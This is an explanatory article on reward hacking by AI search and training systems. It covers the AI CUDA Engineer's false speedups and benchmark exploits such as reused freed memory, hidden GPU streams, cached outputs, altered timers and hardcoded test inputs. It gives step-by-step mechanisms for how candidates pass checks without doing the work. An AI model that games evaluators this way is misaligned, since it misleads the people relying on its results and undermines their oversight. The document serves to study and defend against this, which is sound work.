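# When large-scale AI search exploits its automatic evaluator instead of solving the problem

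## How search with an automatic evaluator works

A language model can write a thousand attempts at the same problem, and for many problems a computer can check them all without a person reading any. A growing number of AI systems for programming, mathematics and engineering work this way. The model produces *candidates*, which may be programs, proofs or designs. An automatic *evaluator* accepts, rejects or scores each one, and the system keeps those that pass or score highest.

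This approach has produced real discoveries. *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023) introduced FunSearch, a Google DeepMind system that improved on the best known results for some well-studied mathematical problems. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) extended the idea from single functions to whole files of code. *Mathematical Exploration and Discovery at Scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) reports tests of AlphaEvolve on 67 problems, in which the system rediscovered the best known solution in most cases and improved on it in several.

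Sometimes, though, the winning candidate passes or gets a high score by exploiting a gap in the evaluator, called a *loophole*, without doing the intended task. Researchers use *reward hacking* to mean any way of raising a measured score that does not serve the goal behind the score. How often it happens depends on what the evaluator measures and how the search picks its winner.

### The generate-and-check loop

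In each turn of the loop, the model receives a description of the task, in some systems together with earlier candidates, and writes a new candidate. A piece of code called the *harness* runs the candidate on inputs and measures its output or its speed. The evaluator turns those measurements into a verdict or a number, and a selection rule determines which candidates to keep. The loop ends when a candidate passes or the *search budget* runs out. The search budget is a limit on the number of candidates, steps or tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes).

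In the simplest version, *repeated sampling*, the model generates each candidate independently. *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) divides the method's success into coverage, the fraction of problems for which at least one candidate is right, and precision, the ability to pick out that candidate. On a set of school competition problems, a small model's coverage rose from 82.9% with 100 candidates to 98.44% with 10,000. But when Brown and colleagues chose the final answer by majority vote or with a learned scoring model, the largest improvement in the share of problems answered correctly over the same range was from 40.50% to 41.41%. The extra candidates helped very little without a reliable way to recognise the right one. For code and formal proofs, Brown and colleagues used unit tests or a proof checker to identify correct candidates and counted every gain in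 coverage as a gain in solved problems, which is valid only if the evaluator is right.

### Three selection rules on one small task

One task in HumanEval, a widely used set of 164 short Python exercises, shows how much the selection rule matters. The program must take two lists and return the elements they share, sorted and without repeats. Given [5, 3, 2, 8] and [3, 2], it should return [2, 3]. Suppose the evaluator tests this pair, the pair [4, 3, 2, 8] and [3, 2, 4], and a pair in which one list is empty.

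A search that *accepts the first pass* draws candidates until one gets all three answers right, then stops. *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (Liu, Xia and colleagues, 2023) shows an incorrect ChatGPT program that would end such a search. The program finds the common elements and sorts them, but its last line converts them to a set, which loses the order. The tests miss this because Python places whole numbers in a small set by their remainder on division by eight, so 2, 3 and 4 happen to come back in ascending order. If both input lists are [6, 8, 1], the 8 comes out first. A first-pass search returns this program whenever the model writes it before a correct one.

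*Best-of-N* needs a number to rank candidates by, so in this version the harness also times each program on long lists. The search draws N candidates and keeps the fastest one that passes. Some candidates will pass the same three tests without sorting at all, and they run faster because they do less work. The first-pass rule selects these programs and correct ones in about the proportion the model writes them, but best-of-N selects a program that doesn't sort if even one appears among the N candidates.

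*Evolutionary search* puts its best programs so far back into the prompt, asks the model to edit them, scores the edited versions, and repeats. If the fastest program lacks the sort, its descendants will tend to lack it too, and the search uses the rest of its budget refining a wrong answer. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada, 2026) warns that one hack with an inflated score can dominate the choice of parents and spread through the population.

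Two papers from IBM Research show search exploiting its evaluator. One of them, *Evolution or Illusion?* (Oved, Pony and colleagues, 2026), tested three evolutionary strategies on ordering database transactions so that the whole batch finishes early. The score was 1,000,000 / (1 + makespan), where makespan is the time until the last transaction finishes. The validity check confirmed that the returned sequence was a permutation of the indices it contained, but not that it included every transaction. One strategy, AdaEvolve, produced a program that scheduled only one of the 100 transactions in each workload, which cut its makespan to 46 and raised its score to 21,277. EvoX was the only strategy whose best program scheduled every transaction, and that program scored 4,386.

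The follow-up, *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* (Oved, Pony and colleagues, 2026), examined the runs. In the worst run, the 69 highest-scoring distinct programs all used the same exploit, and more than a third of all candidates scored at that level. AdaEvolve had seemed to beat independent sampling on this task by a factor of 5.06, but crediting only programs that placed every transaction reduced the factor to 1.02.

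Evolutionary search reports the best score found so far. After t candidates, this is M(t) = max(f(x₁), …, f(x_t)), where f is the score, so it never decreases. A high-scoring exploit therefore stays on top until another candidate outscores it or someone inspects it. The number of candidates can understate how heavily a search optimizes against the evaluator. In AlphaEvolve's "search mode", as Georgiev and colleagues describe it, each candidate is itself a search program with a time limit of, for example, 100 seconds, and it may try millions of constructions before returning the best one.

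### What the evaluators measure

A *test suite*, one of three kinds of evaluator that recur in the documented cases, compares a program's outputs with expected outputs on a fixed list of inputs. It doesn't check the program on any other input, and the list is often short. Liu and colleagues counted an average of 9.6 tests per HumanEval task. When they extended the suite to 764.1 tests per task, measured success rates fell by up to 19.3–28.9%, depending on how many attempts each model had. Extra tests like these can serve as *held-out tests*, which are hidden from the search and used only to evaluate its result.

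A *timing harness* starts a clock, runs the candidate and stops the clock. The measured time does not show whether the candidate did the work while the clock was running, or did it at all, so designers add a correctness check. Loopholes tend to arise when the clock and the check do not cover the same run of the program. The best-known case is the AI CUDA Engineer, a Sakana AI system that made headlines in 2025 with false speedups of GPU code.

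A *proof checker* is much stricter. In a proof assistant such as Lean, a small trusted program called the *proof kernel* checks each step of a formal proof and should reject any proof with a logical gap. The kernel cannot check whether the formal statement means what its author intended. A person or a model has to write a *formalization*, a translation of the mathematical claim into Lean's language, and the kernel will still accept a valid proof of a mistranslated claim. The scripts that run the checker and read its result are also outside the kernel, and they can have bugs.

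### Mistakes, loopholes and wrongly stated tasks

A *false positive* is a wrong candidate that the evaluator accepts. False positives can have different causes, which are useful to distinguish because they need different fixes.

The ChatGPT program that lost the sorted order contains an ordinary mistake. The harness worked correctly but ran too few tests to catch the bug, which one more well-chosen input exposes.

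In other cases, the flaw is in the evaluating code. In Cloudcast, one of the IBM tasks, the goal is to find a cheap plan for broadcasting data across a network. The simulator took its prices from data supplied by the submitted plan instead of from the task's network, so a plan could pass every coverage check and be scored at a fraction of its true cost. Neither rerunning the plan nor adding tests through the same simulator would have exposed the false price. Oved and colleagues could catch it only by comparing the plan's network with the real one.

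In other tasks, the harness measures exactly what its author specified, but the specification leaves something out. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune et al., 2018) collects dozens of anecdotes from researchers who evolve programs and simulated creatures, and many are of this type. In one, physicists wanted low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms and supplied their own well-vetted energy model to score candidates. The algorithm returned an arrangement with every atom at the same point in space. The physicists patched the model, but the next best-scoring arrangement broke a different physical law, and they gave up on the collaboration.

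These categories overlap. One could describe the transaction scheduler's gap as a line missing from the validator or as a task that never required *all* the transactions. Georgiev and colleagues report another case that is hard to classify. Some of their evaluators replaced a condition that must hold everywhere, such as a function staying positive, with a check at a finite set of points, and the search exploited the difference. The evaluator had too few tests, but the search also actively sought out the gaps between them.

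Selecting programs by score is enough to produce exploits, even if the model doesn't intend to cheat, because a program that passes by accident gets the same score as one that passes by design. *Evolving Ranking Functions for Canonical Blow-Ups in Positive Characteristic* (2026), a mathematics paper that used AlphaEvolve, says that the system optimizes whatever the harness measures. Intent, or at least ability, may still change how often exploits appear. Ishibashi and colleagues consider the risk greatest when an agent can read and modify the evaluation code, but search produced the same kinds of exploits long before any program could read its own test suite.

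### Program repair before language models

GenProg, which predates large language models, repaired buggy software through an evolutionary search. It mutated the faulty program, ran the tests, and produced more offspring from the versions that passed more of them. Lehman and colleagues describe three cases in which it exploited its evaluator. In the first, GenProg was repairing a sorting program whose tests checked only that the output was in order. It produced a version that always returned an empty list, which counts as sorted. In the second, the test harness compared each program's output with target files on disk. One mutant deleted those files, after which it and all the other programs received perfect scores. In the third, the harness limited processor time, and GenProg produced programs that slept forever, since sleeping uses no processor time.

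These are anecdotes selected for being funny. *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems* (Qi, Long and colleagues, 2015) gives counts for GenProg, whose developers had reported fixes for 55 of 105 defects in real C programs. It found that GenProg had correctly fixed only 2 of the 105. For 37 of the 55, none of the patches gave correct output even on the inputs in the test suite. Some of the acceptance tests ignored the output and checked only that the program exited with code 0, the conventional signal for "no error".

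Most of the patches that did pass the tests worked by deletion: 104 of 110 amounted to removing one piece of functionality. The logic is simple. A failing test exercises some feature; remove the feature and the failure goes away; if no other test needs the feature, the whole suite passes. Some of these patches removed security checks and introduced buffer overflows. To make the point, Qi and colleagues built a system called Kali that could do nothing except delete. It found passing patches for 27 defects, against 18 for GenProg, and correct ones for 3. (Deletion is occasionally the right repair. *A Comprehensive Study of Code-removal Patches in Automated Program Repair* (2020) shows a Kali patch to the PHP language that does the same as the developers' own fix.)

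Qi and colleagues then reran GenProg on the defects it had patched incorrectly, using corrected scripts and new tests that exposed the bad patches. It produced no patches. One likely reason is that GenProg could not generate correct patches for most of the defects. A later repair system could express correct patches for 20 of the 105 defects, and GenProg could have made only 3 of those patches. When a search can hardly ever produce a correct candidate, nearly all the candidates that its evaluator accepts will be wrong, even if the evaluator accepts very few of the wrong candidates it checks.

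### Three meanings of "rate"

A statement such as "the system exploits its evaluator 5% of the time" can therefore mean different things. Suppose, with invented numbers, that in the common-elements task 960 of 1,000 candidates fail the tests, 30 are correct, and 10 pass without ever sorting.

The *per-candidate rate* is the chance that a single new candidate is a false positive, here 1%. The *false share* is the fraction of accepted candidates that are false, here 10 out of 40, or 25%. *An Analysis of the Search Spaces for Generate and Validate Patch Generation Systems* (Long and Rinard, 2016) reports that only 5 of the 110 GenProg patches that passed were correct, a false share of 95%. The *chance that the final winner is false* depends on the selection rule. It is 25% if the search accepts the first program that passes, but 100% if the search keeps the fastest of all 1,000 and skipping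 the sort always saves time.

Drawing more independent candidates for the same task doesn't change the per-candidate rate or the expected false share, but it raises the chance that best-of-N picks a false winner. In evolutionary search, all three can change because new candidates descend from old ones. A better model also affects the three measures differently. If it produced 60 correct candidates instead of 30, and still produced 10 that return unsorted output, the false share would fall from 25% to 14%, but the fastest program would still be wrong.

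When AdaEvolve was used to write transaction schedulers, the share of runs that ended in an exploit was much lower than the chance that the best of several runs was one. Oved and colleagues ran it 40 times, and 2 runs (5%) ended on the program that schedules one transaction per workload. That program outscored everything else by a factor of about four, so anyone who keeps the best of several runs gets it whenever one of those two is among them. The chance of that is 44% for ten runs picked at random from the 40, and 100% for all 40. Averaging offers little protection. AdaEvolve also had the highest average score per run, with 4,766 against 4,255 and 4,229 for its rivals. If both exploiting runs scored about 21,277, the other 38 averaged roughly 3,900, which would have put AdaEvolve last.

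## The AI CUDA Engineer's false speedups

On 20 February 2025, the Japanese startup Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, a system that writes GPU *kernels*. A kernel is a small program that runs one operation, such as a matrix multiplication, on a graphics processor. Most of an AI model's computing time goes to such operations, and few engineers can write fast kernels for them. The system is named after CUDA, Nvidia's platform for programming its GPUs. It takes an operation written in PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, and uses language models to search for a kernel that gives the same output in less time.

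Sakana claimed speedups of 10 to 100 times over PyTorch on common operations and up to 5 times over existing CUDA kernels (Halfacree, 2025, *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*). It also published the kernels, but outside users who ran them could not reproduce the speedups. One kernel, listed at about 150 times the speed of PyTorch, was about 3 times slower than PyTorch. By 22 February, Sakana had apologised and admitted that its search had found a way around the correctness check.

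### How the search chose its winners

Sakana described the search in *The AI CUDA Engineer* (Lange, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) and later amended the report to mention the exploit. The tasks came from KernelBench, a benchmark of 250 PyTorch programs: 100 single operations, 100 short sequences of operations and 50 complete network architectures. The benchmark's harness runs each kernel on random inputs, compares the output with that of the PyTorch program, and measures the elapsed time (Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab, *KernelBench*). The *speedup* is PyTorch's time divided by the kernel's time, so anything below 1 is a slowdown.

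The AI CUDA Engineer worked in four stages. In the first, a model rewrote the PyTorch program as a plain function that took all the program's parameters as explicit inputs. In the second, a model translated that function into CUDA. If the kernel failed to compile or gave the wrong output, another model call summarised the error and the translator tried again.

The third stage was the evolutionary search. The system generated four new kernels in each of ten generations, or 40 per task, using a pool of models that included o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o. The prompt showed the model up to five earlier kernels that had passed the correctness check, sorted from slowest to fastest so that the model could work out what had made the later ones faster. Some prompts asked for a *crossover*, a new kernel that combined ideas from several parents. To choose the parents, the system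 grouped similar kernels and took the fastest from each group.

In the fourth stage, the system stored finished kernels in an archive, from which it could retrieve examples when it worked on related tasks.

Kernels therefore had to pass a correctness check, and after that only their speed mattered. The result for each task was the fastest kernel that had passed. A broken kernel that passed the check with a huge false speedup could spread through the search, as the one-transaction scheduler did, and the archive could carry it into the prompts for other tasks. Lange and colleagues do not report how often either happened.

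Forty candidates per task is few compared with the 10,000 samples per problem that Brown and colleagues drew, but it adds up to 10,000 kernels over the whole benchmark. Sakana's released archive, which also covers other experiments, holds 30,615 kernels, of which the harness had marked 17,481 correct.

### The memory exploit

When a program has finished with a block of GPU memory, PyTorch keeps the block and reuses it for the next request of a suitable size, because getting new memory from the GPU driver is slow. A kernel that needs space for its output usually calls torch.empty, which returns a block without erasing its old contents. This is safe in a correct kernel, which overwrites every entry.

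To see how the exploit works, suppose the task is to multiply two matrices whose product is a 4,096 × 4,096 table of 32-bit numbers, which takes up 64 MiB.

1. The harness runs the PyTorch program on random inputs, and the correct answer fills a 64 MiB block.
2. The harness keeps a copy of the answer for the comparison, and PyTorch frees the original block with the numbers still in it.
3. The candidate asks for an empty 64 MiB output buffer. PyTorch gives it the block that it has just freed.
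4. The candidate writes nothing to the buffer.
5. The harness compares the buffer with its saved copy. Every entry matches, so it marks the candidate correct.

The second copy can be accidental. Suppose the PyTorch program multiplies two lower-triangular matrices (all zeros above the diagonal) and then sets everything above the diagonal to zero. It frees the intermediate product as it finishes. The product of two lower-triangular matrices is also lower-triangular, so the freed block already contains the final answer.

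Testing on more random inputs doesn't catch the memory exploit, because for each input the harness computes the correct answer before running the candidate and leaves it in the same place in memory. To catch the exploit, the harness has to make sure the answer isn't there when the candidate runs, for instance by running the candidate before the reference or by filling free memory with junk.

The same candidate also gets the best possible time, so no kernel that does the work can outrank it. Multiplying two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices takes about 137 billion arithmetic operations and requires writing 64 MiB of results. A kernel that does neither takes only as long as its launch. If PyTorch took 3 milliseconds and an empty launch took 0.02 milliseconds, which are invented but plausible timings, the speedup would be 150. The false speedup grows with the amount of work the operation requires.

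An ordinary bug could have started this, such as one that makes a kernel exit early or cover only part of its output. The Scrapbox wiki page *AI CUDA Engineer*, which collects Japanese reactions to the incident, quotes a similar guess from a user called @kyo_takano. He thought the harness treated matching outputs as proof of an equivalent computation, and that unexpected behaviour in a kernel let the previous result pass the check. He also thought that nobody had intended this and that it could be detected only afterwards.

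The second part of that defence is harder to accept, because others had already run into the problem. *Measuring Automated Kernel Engineering* (2025), published by the AI evaluation organisation METR six days before Sakana's announcement, describes what looks like the same exploit. After inspecting model-written kernels by hand, METR discarded one result that was far too fast, because it believed that torch.empty had reallocated the memory of the correct reference solution. Sakana itself had thrown out some early results because the system had reused output from an earlier PyTorch run, according to the original text of Halfacree's article, written before the company's admission. Either Sakana's first fix was incomplete or the search found another way to reach the same memory.

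### What Sakana confirmed and what it left open

Sakana credited an outside user, @main_horse, with testing the published kernels and showing that the system had found a way to "cheat". Import AI (2025), a newsletter on AI research, also attributed the discovery to a Twitter user who had examined some of the kernels.

Sakana's statement, which Scrapbox reproduces in full, confirmed that a memory exploit in the evaluation code had let the system avoid the correctness check. The statement does not mention freed blocks or torch.empty, so the step-by-step account above is based on outside diagnosis and METR's matching case, though it is consistent with what Sakana said. Sakana added that the system could find other exploits in the benchmark's tasks. The company said it had made the evaluation and profiling code more robust to eliminate "many" of the loopholes, and it promised a revised paper.

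How many kernels the exploit affected is still unclear. The statement puts it at "a number of cases", while the amended report has "a small percentage of cases". Neither gives a count, or explains whether a case is a candidate, an accepted kernel or a task. The difference matters a great deal. One percent of the 17,481 kernels marked correct would be about 175, and if they were spread across tasks they could supply the winner for a large part of a 250-task benchmark. (A later section explains why picking the maximum favours exploits.)

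After the amendment, the headline figures were far below 10 to 100 times. In the version of the report that acknowledges the exploit, Lange and colleagues report that the best kernel at least matched PyTorch on 186 of the 250 tasks. The median speedup was 1.52 times on those 186 tasks and 1.34 times on all 250. Both medians are consistent with what Sakana's chief executive, David Ha, told Nikkei Asia soon after the admission. According to Techmeme's *Sakana CEO David Ha says its AI CUDA Engineer "cheated" to speed up training*, he expected the gains to be "closer to the 10% to 100% level", which means speedups of 1.1 to 2 times.

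The amended report is inconsistent about lower-triangular matrix multiplication. It lists the task as an example of a strong speedup, but its main results for the task are speedups of 0.65 and 0.77, both slower than PyTorch. In an experiment on crossover, the same task reaches 4.41 when the system combines kernels every two generations and only 0.49 when it never does. The report doesn't establish whether the 4.41 comes from an exploit that survived the revision or from a genuine speedup, which is possible because about half the entries of each matrix are zeros and a good kernel can skip them.

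### Fast kernels for badly designed tasks

The "other exploits" in Sakana's statement work differently from the memory exploit. The kernels can give the right output and run in the measured time, but a reader still learns almost nothing from the speedup about making PyTorch faster.

The clearest example is multiplication by a diagonal matrix, which Sakana promoted as running at around 57 times PyTorch's speed. *CUDA-L1* (2025), a paper on another system for writing kernels, prints the benchmark's reference code. The code takes the diagonal as a list of N numbers, builds the full N × N matrix from it, and does an ordinary matrix multiplication. Each entry of the answer takes N multiplications, all but one of them by zero. A kernel that scales each row of the second matrix by one number gets the same answer with one multiplication per entry. *CUDA-L1* reports a 64-fold speedup on this task,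 but a PyTorch user could avoid most of the waste by rewriting one line, without a new kernel.

Another task ends in an operation that erases its own input. It applies a three-dimensional convolution, averages the result over its channels, adds a constant, applies a softmax across the channels, then a function called tanh, and finally multiplies by a fixed number. Softmax turns a list of numbers into positive shares that sum to 1. After the averaging only one channel is left, and the share of a single number is always 1:

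softmax(x) = eˣ / eˣ = 1

So the correct output is tanh(1) times the fixed number, whatever the input. One kernel from the search contains a comment noting this, and it writes the constant into every position. It ran 123.6 times faster than PyTorch. Its code still includes the convolution loops but never uses their result, so the compiler probably deleted them.

A third task applies a convolution and a group normalization, then averages all the values. The normalization shifts each group of values to a mean of zero, so with standard settings the final average hardly depends on the input, and a kernel can leave out the convolution here too.

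The February report lists all three tasks among its highlights, at 56.76, 84.01 and 84.67 times PyTorch's speed, and its abstract claims improvements of at least 50 times for diagonal multiplication and fused 3D convolutions. Lange and colleagues knew that METR had filtered out KernelBench's trivial and abnormal tasks, but they used the tasks unchanged so that others could compare results. They write that they checked their top kernels for exploitative or trivial code. Seven months later, Sakana researchers presented kernels for the diagonal and softmax tasks as examples of cheating.

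The choice of baseline can distort a result even when the task is sound. The February report lists a kernel for layer normalization, a standard step in language models, at 7.84 times the speed of ordinary PyTorch. The kernel is only 0.69 times as fast as torch.compile, PyTorch's built-in optimizer, so switching to it would have slowed down a user who had already turned on the optimizer.

### robust-kbench and the speedups that survived

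Sakana published a fuller response in September 2025. *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (Lange, Sun and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark, robust-kbench, and an updated search that used newer models, including o3, o4-mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1.

They first ran the new search on the 200 KernelBench tasks that consist of single operations or short sequences. The average speedup was 3.13 times, but it fell to 1.49 when they removed the tasks they considered contaminated, so less than a quarter of the apparent gain remained. A few extreme values can inflate an average like this. If the 3.13 includes the diagonal kernel (51.2 times) and the softmax kernel (123.6 times), those two alone contribute 0.87 of it.

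The filter removed a task if its outputs all lay between −0.01 and 0.01, where rounding errors can hide a wrong answer. It also removed tasks whose outputs barely varied between random seeds, barely responded to the input, or were nearly uniform. Finally, Claude 3.7 Sonnet looked for reference programs that wasted work. Together these rules excluded nearly 90 of the 200 tasks, whereas METR had found about 40 problematic ones in the benchmark as a whole. Most of the exclusions rest on Claude's judgement alone. Some of the excluded tasks may have held honest gains, so 1.49 is best read as an average for the tasks that remained. (KernelBench's developers later repaired the benchmark themselves, as the next section describes.)

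robust-kbench tests each kernel with several sets of starting parameters and several input configurations, so a kernel that hardcodes one answer should fail. It also measures running time in more than one way. The tasks come from real workloads: a small network that reads handwritten digits, the image classifier ResNet-18 and the language model Llama. Some tasks cover the *backward pass*, the computation of gradients that training requires, which the February system had left out.

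The updated search also used language models to screen kernels before the hardware tests. In each generation it wrote eight kernels, and three model-based verifiers judged whether each one would compile, access memory safely and give accurate numbers. Only the four most promising were tested on a GPU. On small balanced sets of 30 kernels, the verifiers were right 82%, 80% and 73% of the time respectively, where guessing would score 50%. With their help, the share of working forward-pass kernels rose from 55–70% to 80–85%. These figures show that the verifiers save GPU time, but they cover ordinary errors, so they are weak evidence that the verifiers would catch an exploit.

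On twelve robust-kbench tasks, the best kernels ran up to 2.5 times faster than ordinary PyTorch in the forward pass, with smaller gains in the backward pass. Lange and colleagues had tuned each kernel for speed on a single input configuration, so they also timed some of them on input shapes that the search had not used. The kernel for a ResNet block kept its advantage, but those for layer normalization and for a simple layer of the digit-reading network got worse, which the researchers interpret as overfitting to the original configuration.

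## False speedups in later GPU kernel benchmarks

Other groups that used KernelBench to train or test kernel-writing models also ran into exploits, and several counted what they found. Their figures show that there are many ways to fool a kernel benchmark besides the memory exploit, and that some of the apparent progress came from a slow baseline and involved no trick.

### Work that the timer does not cover

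*CUDA-L1*, the system with the 64-fold speedup on diagonal matrices, trains a language model to write faster kernels. In an early version, 82 of 250 generated implementations (32.8%) exploited the same loophole in KernelBench's timing code, and the apparent overall speedup was 18-fold.

A GPU takes its work from queues called *streams*. It runs the operations within a stream in order, but operations in different streams can run at the same time. KernelBench timed a candidate like this:

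1. The harness puts a start marker in the main stream.
2. It calls the candidate.
3. It puts an end marker in the main stream.
4. It waits for the GPU to finish everything, then reads the time between the markers.

An ordinary candidate puts its work in the main stream, so the GPU can't reach the end marker until the work is done. The 82 implementations created extra streams and put work there. This left little or nothing between the two markers in the main stream, so the GPU passed from one to the other almost at once and the measured time was falsely short. Unlike a kernel that uses the memory exploit, these implementations did the computation and gave the right output, so a correctness check couldn't catch them.

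The fix is to make the main stream wait for all the candidate's other streams before the harness records the end marker. A candidate can still legitimately run independent operations in parallel, but the clock now runs until the last of them finishes. *CUDA-L1* reports that changing the prompt was not enough to solve the problem.

The 18-fold figure also shows how much a minority of kernels can raise an average. If it is a mean over all 250 implementations, and the other 168 averaged about 3 times PyTorch's speed (roughly what the final system achieved), then the 82 must have averaged nearly 50 times PyTorch's speed.

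Training turned up more loopholes. Some kernels reduced the batch size or other dimensions of the task, which reduced the work. Others stored each result under the memory address of its input and returned the stored result when the address came up again. This should fail when the new input holds different numbers, but in a few cases the old answer was close enough to the new one to pass. Outside users on GitHub found another exploit, *lazy evaluation*, in which the candidate returns an object that looks like a finished table of numbers but does the calculation only after timing has ended, when the harness compares it with the reference.

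After these repairs, the mean speedup was 3.12 and the median 1.42. The mean still covers all 250 KernelBench tasks, including badly designed ones like the diagonal multiplication, so the median better reflects the typical speedup.

### When the model learns from the exploit

The 82 implementations do not tell us how often a search with a fixed model would find the stream loophole. *CUDA-L1* uses *reinforcement learning*, which adjusts the model itself so that it becomes more likely to write the kinds of candidates that scored well. An exploit that works on one task can therefore become a habit on others. With a fixed model, an earlier exploit can influence new candidates only through the prompt. (The paper also ran evolutionary searches with fixed models, the best of which reached a mean speedup of 1.41, but it gives no exploit counts for them.)

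*Kevin* (Baronio, Marsella and colleagues, 2025) explains why exploits can take over during training. The paper's system, also called Kevin, learned from 180 KernelBench tasks. A correct kernel received a reward of 0.3 plus its speedup, and an incorrect one received zero. In early experiments, a small 7-billion-parameter model often copied the PyTorch program it was supposed to replace, or wrapped it in code that fell back on the original. A copy gives the right output at about PyTorch's speed, so its reward is about 1.3.

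The small model rarely wrote a working kernel of its own, so the copies were likely to be the only candidates with any reward. The training method then magnified their advantage. It draws a group of candidates for the same task and converts each reward r into an *advantage*, which determines how strongly the training step pushes the model towards that candidate:

advantage = (r − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

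If k of n candidates earn the same reward and the rest earn nothing, the formula gives each successful candidate an advantage of √((n − k)/k), whatever the size of the reward. When a copy is the only success in a group of 16, its advantage is √15, or about 3.9. If eight honest kernels had earned the same reward, the copy's advantage would be only about 0.9, and the honest kernels together would have eight times as much influence on the model's update as the copy.

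A shortage of correct candidates also explains GenProg's high false share. In reinforcement learning, the shortage also raises the per-candidate rate, because each step makes copies more likely in the next batch.

Baronio and colleagues switched to a stronger model, QwQ-32B, which could earn rewards without cheating from the start. That helped, but some of its kernels still only merged simple operations, such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, and left the computationally heavy convolution in PyTorch. The researchers then gave zero reward to any answer that used PyTorch's functional operators.

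Such tricks persist even with a much stronger model. *Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation* (Tehrani, Emara and colleagues, 2026) lists six that the researchers observed. In one, the program defines a kernel but never runs it. In another, PyTorch does the real computation and a custom kernel adds zero to the result. The researchers trace the code from its entry point to confirm that it can reach a kernel, but a kernel that adds zero passes that test, so they also use a language model to review the code. These tricks mostly inflate the number of tasks a model seems to have solved. They don't produce large speedups, because PyTorch still does the computation.

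### 589 rejected submissions

Nvidia's *SOL-ExecBench* (Lin, Modi and colleagues, 2026) is the best source for a count of exploits from a search that did not retrain its model. Language-model agents tried to speed up the PyTorch code for 235 tasks from 124 AI models. Several agents worked on each task independently, and after each round the system passed the valid submissions to the next group of agents, who could build on them. An exploit that the evaluator accepted could therefore spread, as in evolutionary search.

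The harness and a language-model judge together rejected 589 submissions, or 14.5% of the total, for exploiting the evaluator.

| Exploit | Rejected | Share of all submissions | What the code does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower precision | 259 | 6.4% | Computes with shorter, less exact numbers and converts the result back |
| Altered timing functions | 134 | 3.3% | Replaces functions that the harness uses to measure time |
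| Hidden streams | 100 | 2.5% | Moves work to a stream that the timer does not cover |
| Cached outputs | 67 | 1.6% | Saves the answer during the correctness check and returns it during timing |
| Other | 29 | 0.7% | Hides work in background threads, or skips it after the first check, for example |

Altering the timer is plainly cheating, because it changes the measured time without making the kernel any faster. Hidden streams and cached outputs are also cheating, because in all three cases a user who installed the kernel would never see the advertised speed.

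Lower precision is harder to judge. A kernel that computes with 16-bit numbers instead of 32-bit ones does run faster, and many AI models can tolerate some loss of accuracy. Lin and colleagues allow a kernel to compute at lower precision if its input and output types match and its results stay within tight error limits. The 259 rejections therefore depend partly on where they set those limits. Without those rejections, about 8% of submissions would have been rejected.

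A *CUDA graph* records a series of GPU operations once so that a program can replay them with less overhead. In one submission, the kernel ran during the recording and filled in the correct output, but the recording was on a different stream and missed the kernel, so the timing loop replayed an empty graph. Lin and colleagues classify this as an exploit, but it may have been accidental, since a programmer who forgot to pass along the right stream would get the same result.

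The 14.5% is a rate of detected attempts, so it can't be compared with the share of false results in earlier cases, where the evaluator had accepted the bad candidates. Lin and colleagues don't estimate how many exploits went undetected or how many legitimate kernels the judge rejected. Because new exploits still appear occasionally, a person reviews every kernel before it enters the benchmark's official baseline.

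### A fairer baseline and harder tests

*KernelBench v0.1*, from the Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab, had meanwhile fixed many of the tasks that METR filtered out. In tasks where a softmax followed an average and always returned 1, for example, the benchmark's developers changed the order of the operations. They kept some of the odd tasks that METR had flagged because they thought the same patterns occurred in real models. The new version also has an option to generate more varied test inputs.

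Dozens of the original tasks took only microseconds on an H100, one of Nvidia's data-centre GPUs, so the fixed time needed to launch a kernel could hide the difference between a fast kernel and a slow one. Stanford's Scaling Intelligence Lab enlarged the inputs until most tasks took between 1 and 15 milliseconds. The ReLU task, for example, went from 0.013 to 6.97 milliseconds.

Measured speedups could still be misleading. In *KernelBench-Verified*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested seven recent models, generating five kernels per task with each model and keeping the fastest correct one. They then corrected the baseline and the correctness tests.

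The baseline correction concerns *TF32*, a mode in which Nvidia GPUs round the inputs of a 32-bit matrix multiplication so that fast specialised circuits can perform it. PyTorch users can turn TF32 on with one line of code, but KernelBench's standard baseline leaves it off. A generated kernel that does little more than turn it on can therefore appear several times faster than PyTorch. Zhang and colleagues turned TF32 on for the baseline too.

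The other correction adds hidden correctness tests. Most of the standard inputs are random numbers between 0 and 1. Zhang and colleagues reran each kernel with the inputs multiplied by 3, by 0.01 and by −1, and discarded it if any answer was wrong. GPT-5.5's kernel for the ReLU task best shows why these tests are needed. ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged, and all the test inputs were positive. If the input had the dimensions used in the test, the program returned it untouched, for a reported speedup of 374 times. For any other dimensions, it ran a real ReLU kernel. The prompt had included the code that generates the test inputs, which gave the model enough information to find this shortcut.

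With both corrections, GPT-5.5's average speedup fell from 1.43 to 0.88, so its kernels were typically slower than PyTorch. It was still the best of the seven models, none of which averaged above 1 at any of the three difficulty levels. On tasks that chain several operations together, most of the drop came from the new baseline. Turning TF32 on lowered GPT-5.5's average from 1.67 to 0.88, and the hidden tests lowered it only slightly more, to 0.85. On single operations, the hidden tests lowered the average from 1.37 to 1.17, and the new baseline lowered it to 0.90.

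These are geometric means, which reduce the effect of extreme values. If one of 250 tasks has a true speedup of 1 but is falsely recorded as a 374-fold speedup, the geometric mean rises by about 2%. An ordinary average would rise by about 1.5, so a set of kernels that only match PyTorch would appear to be 2.5 times as fast.

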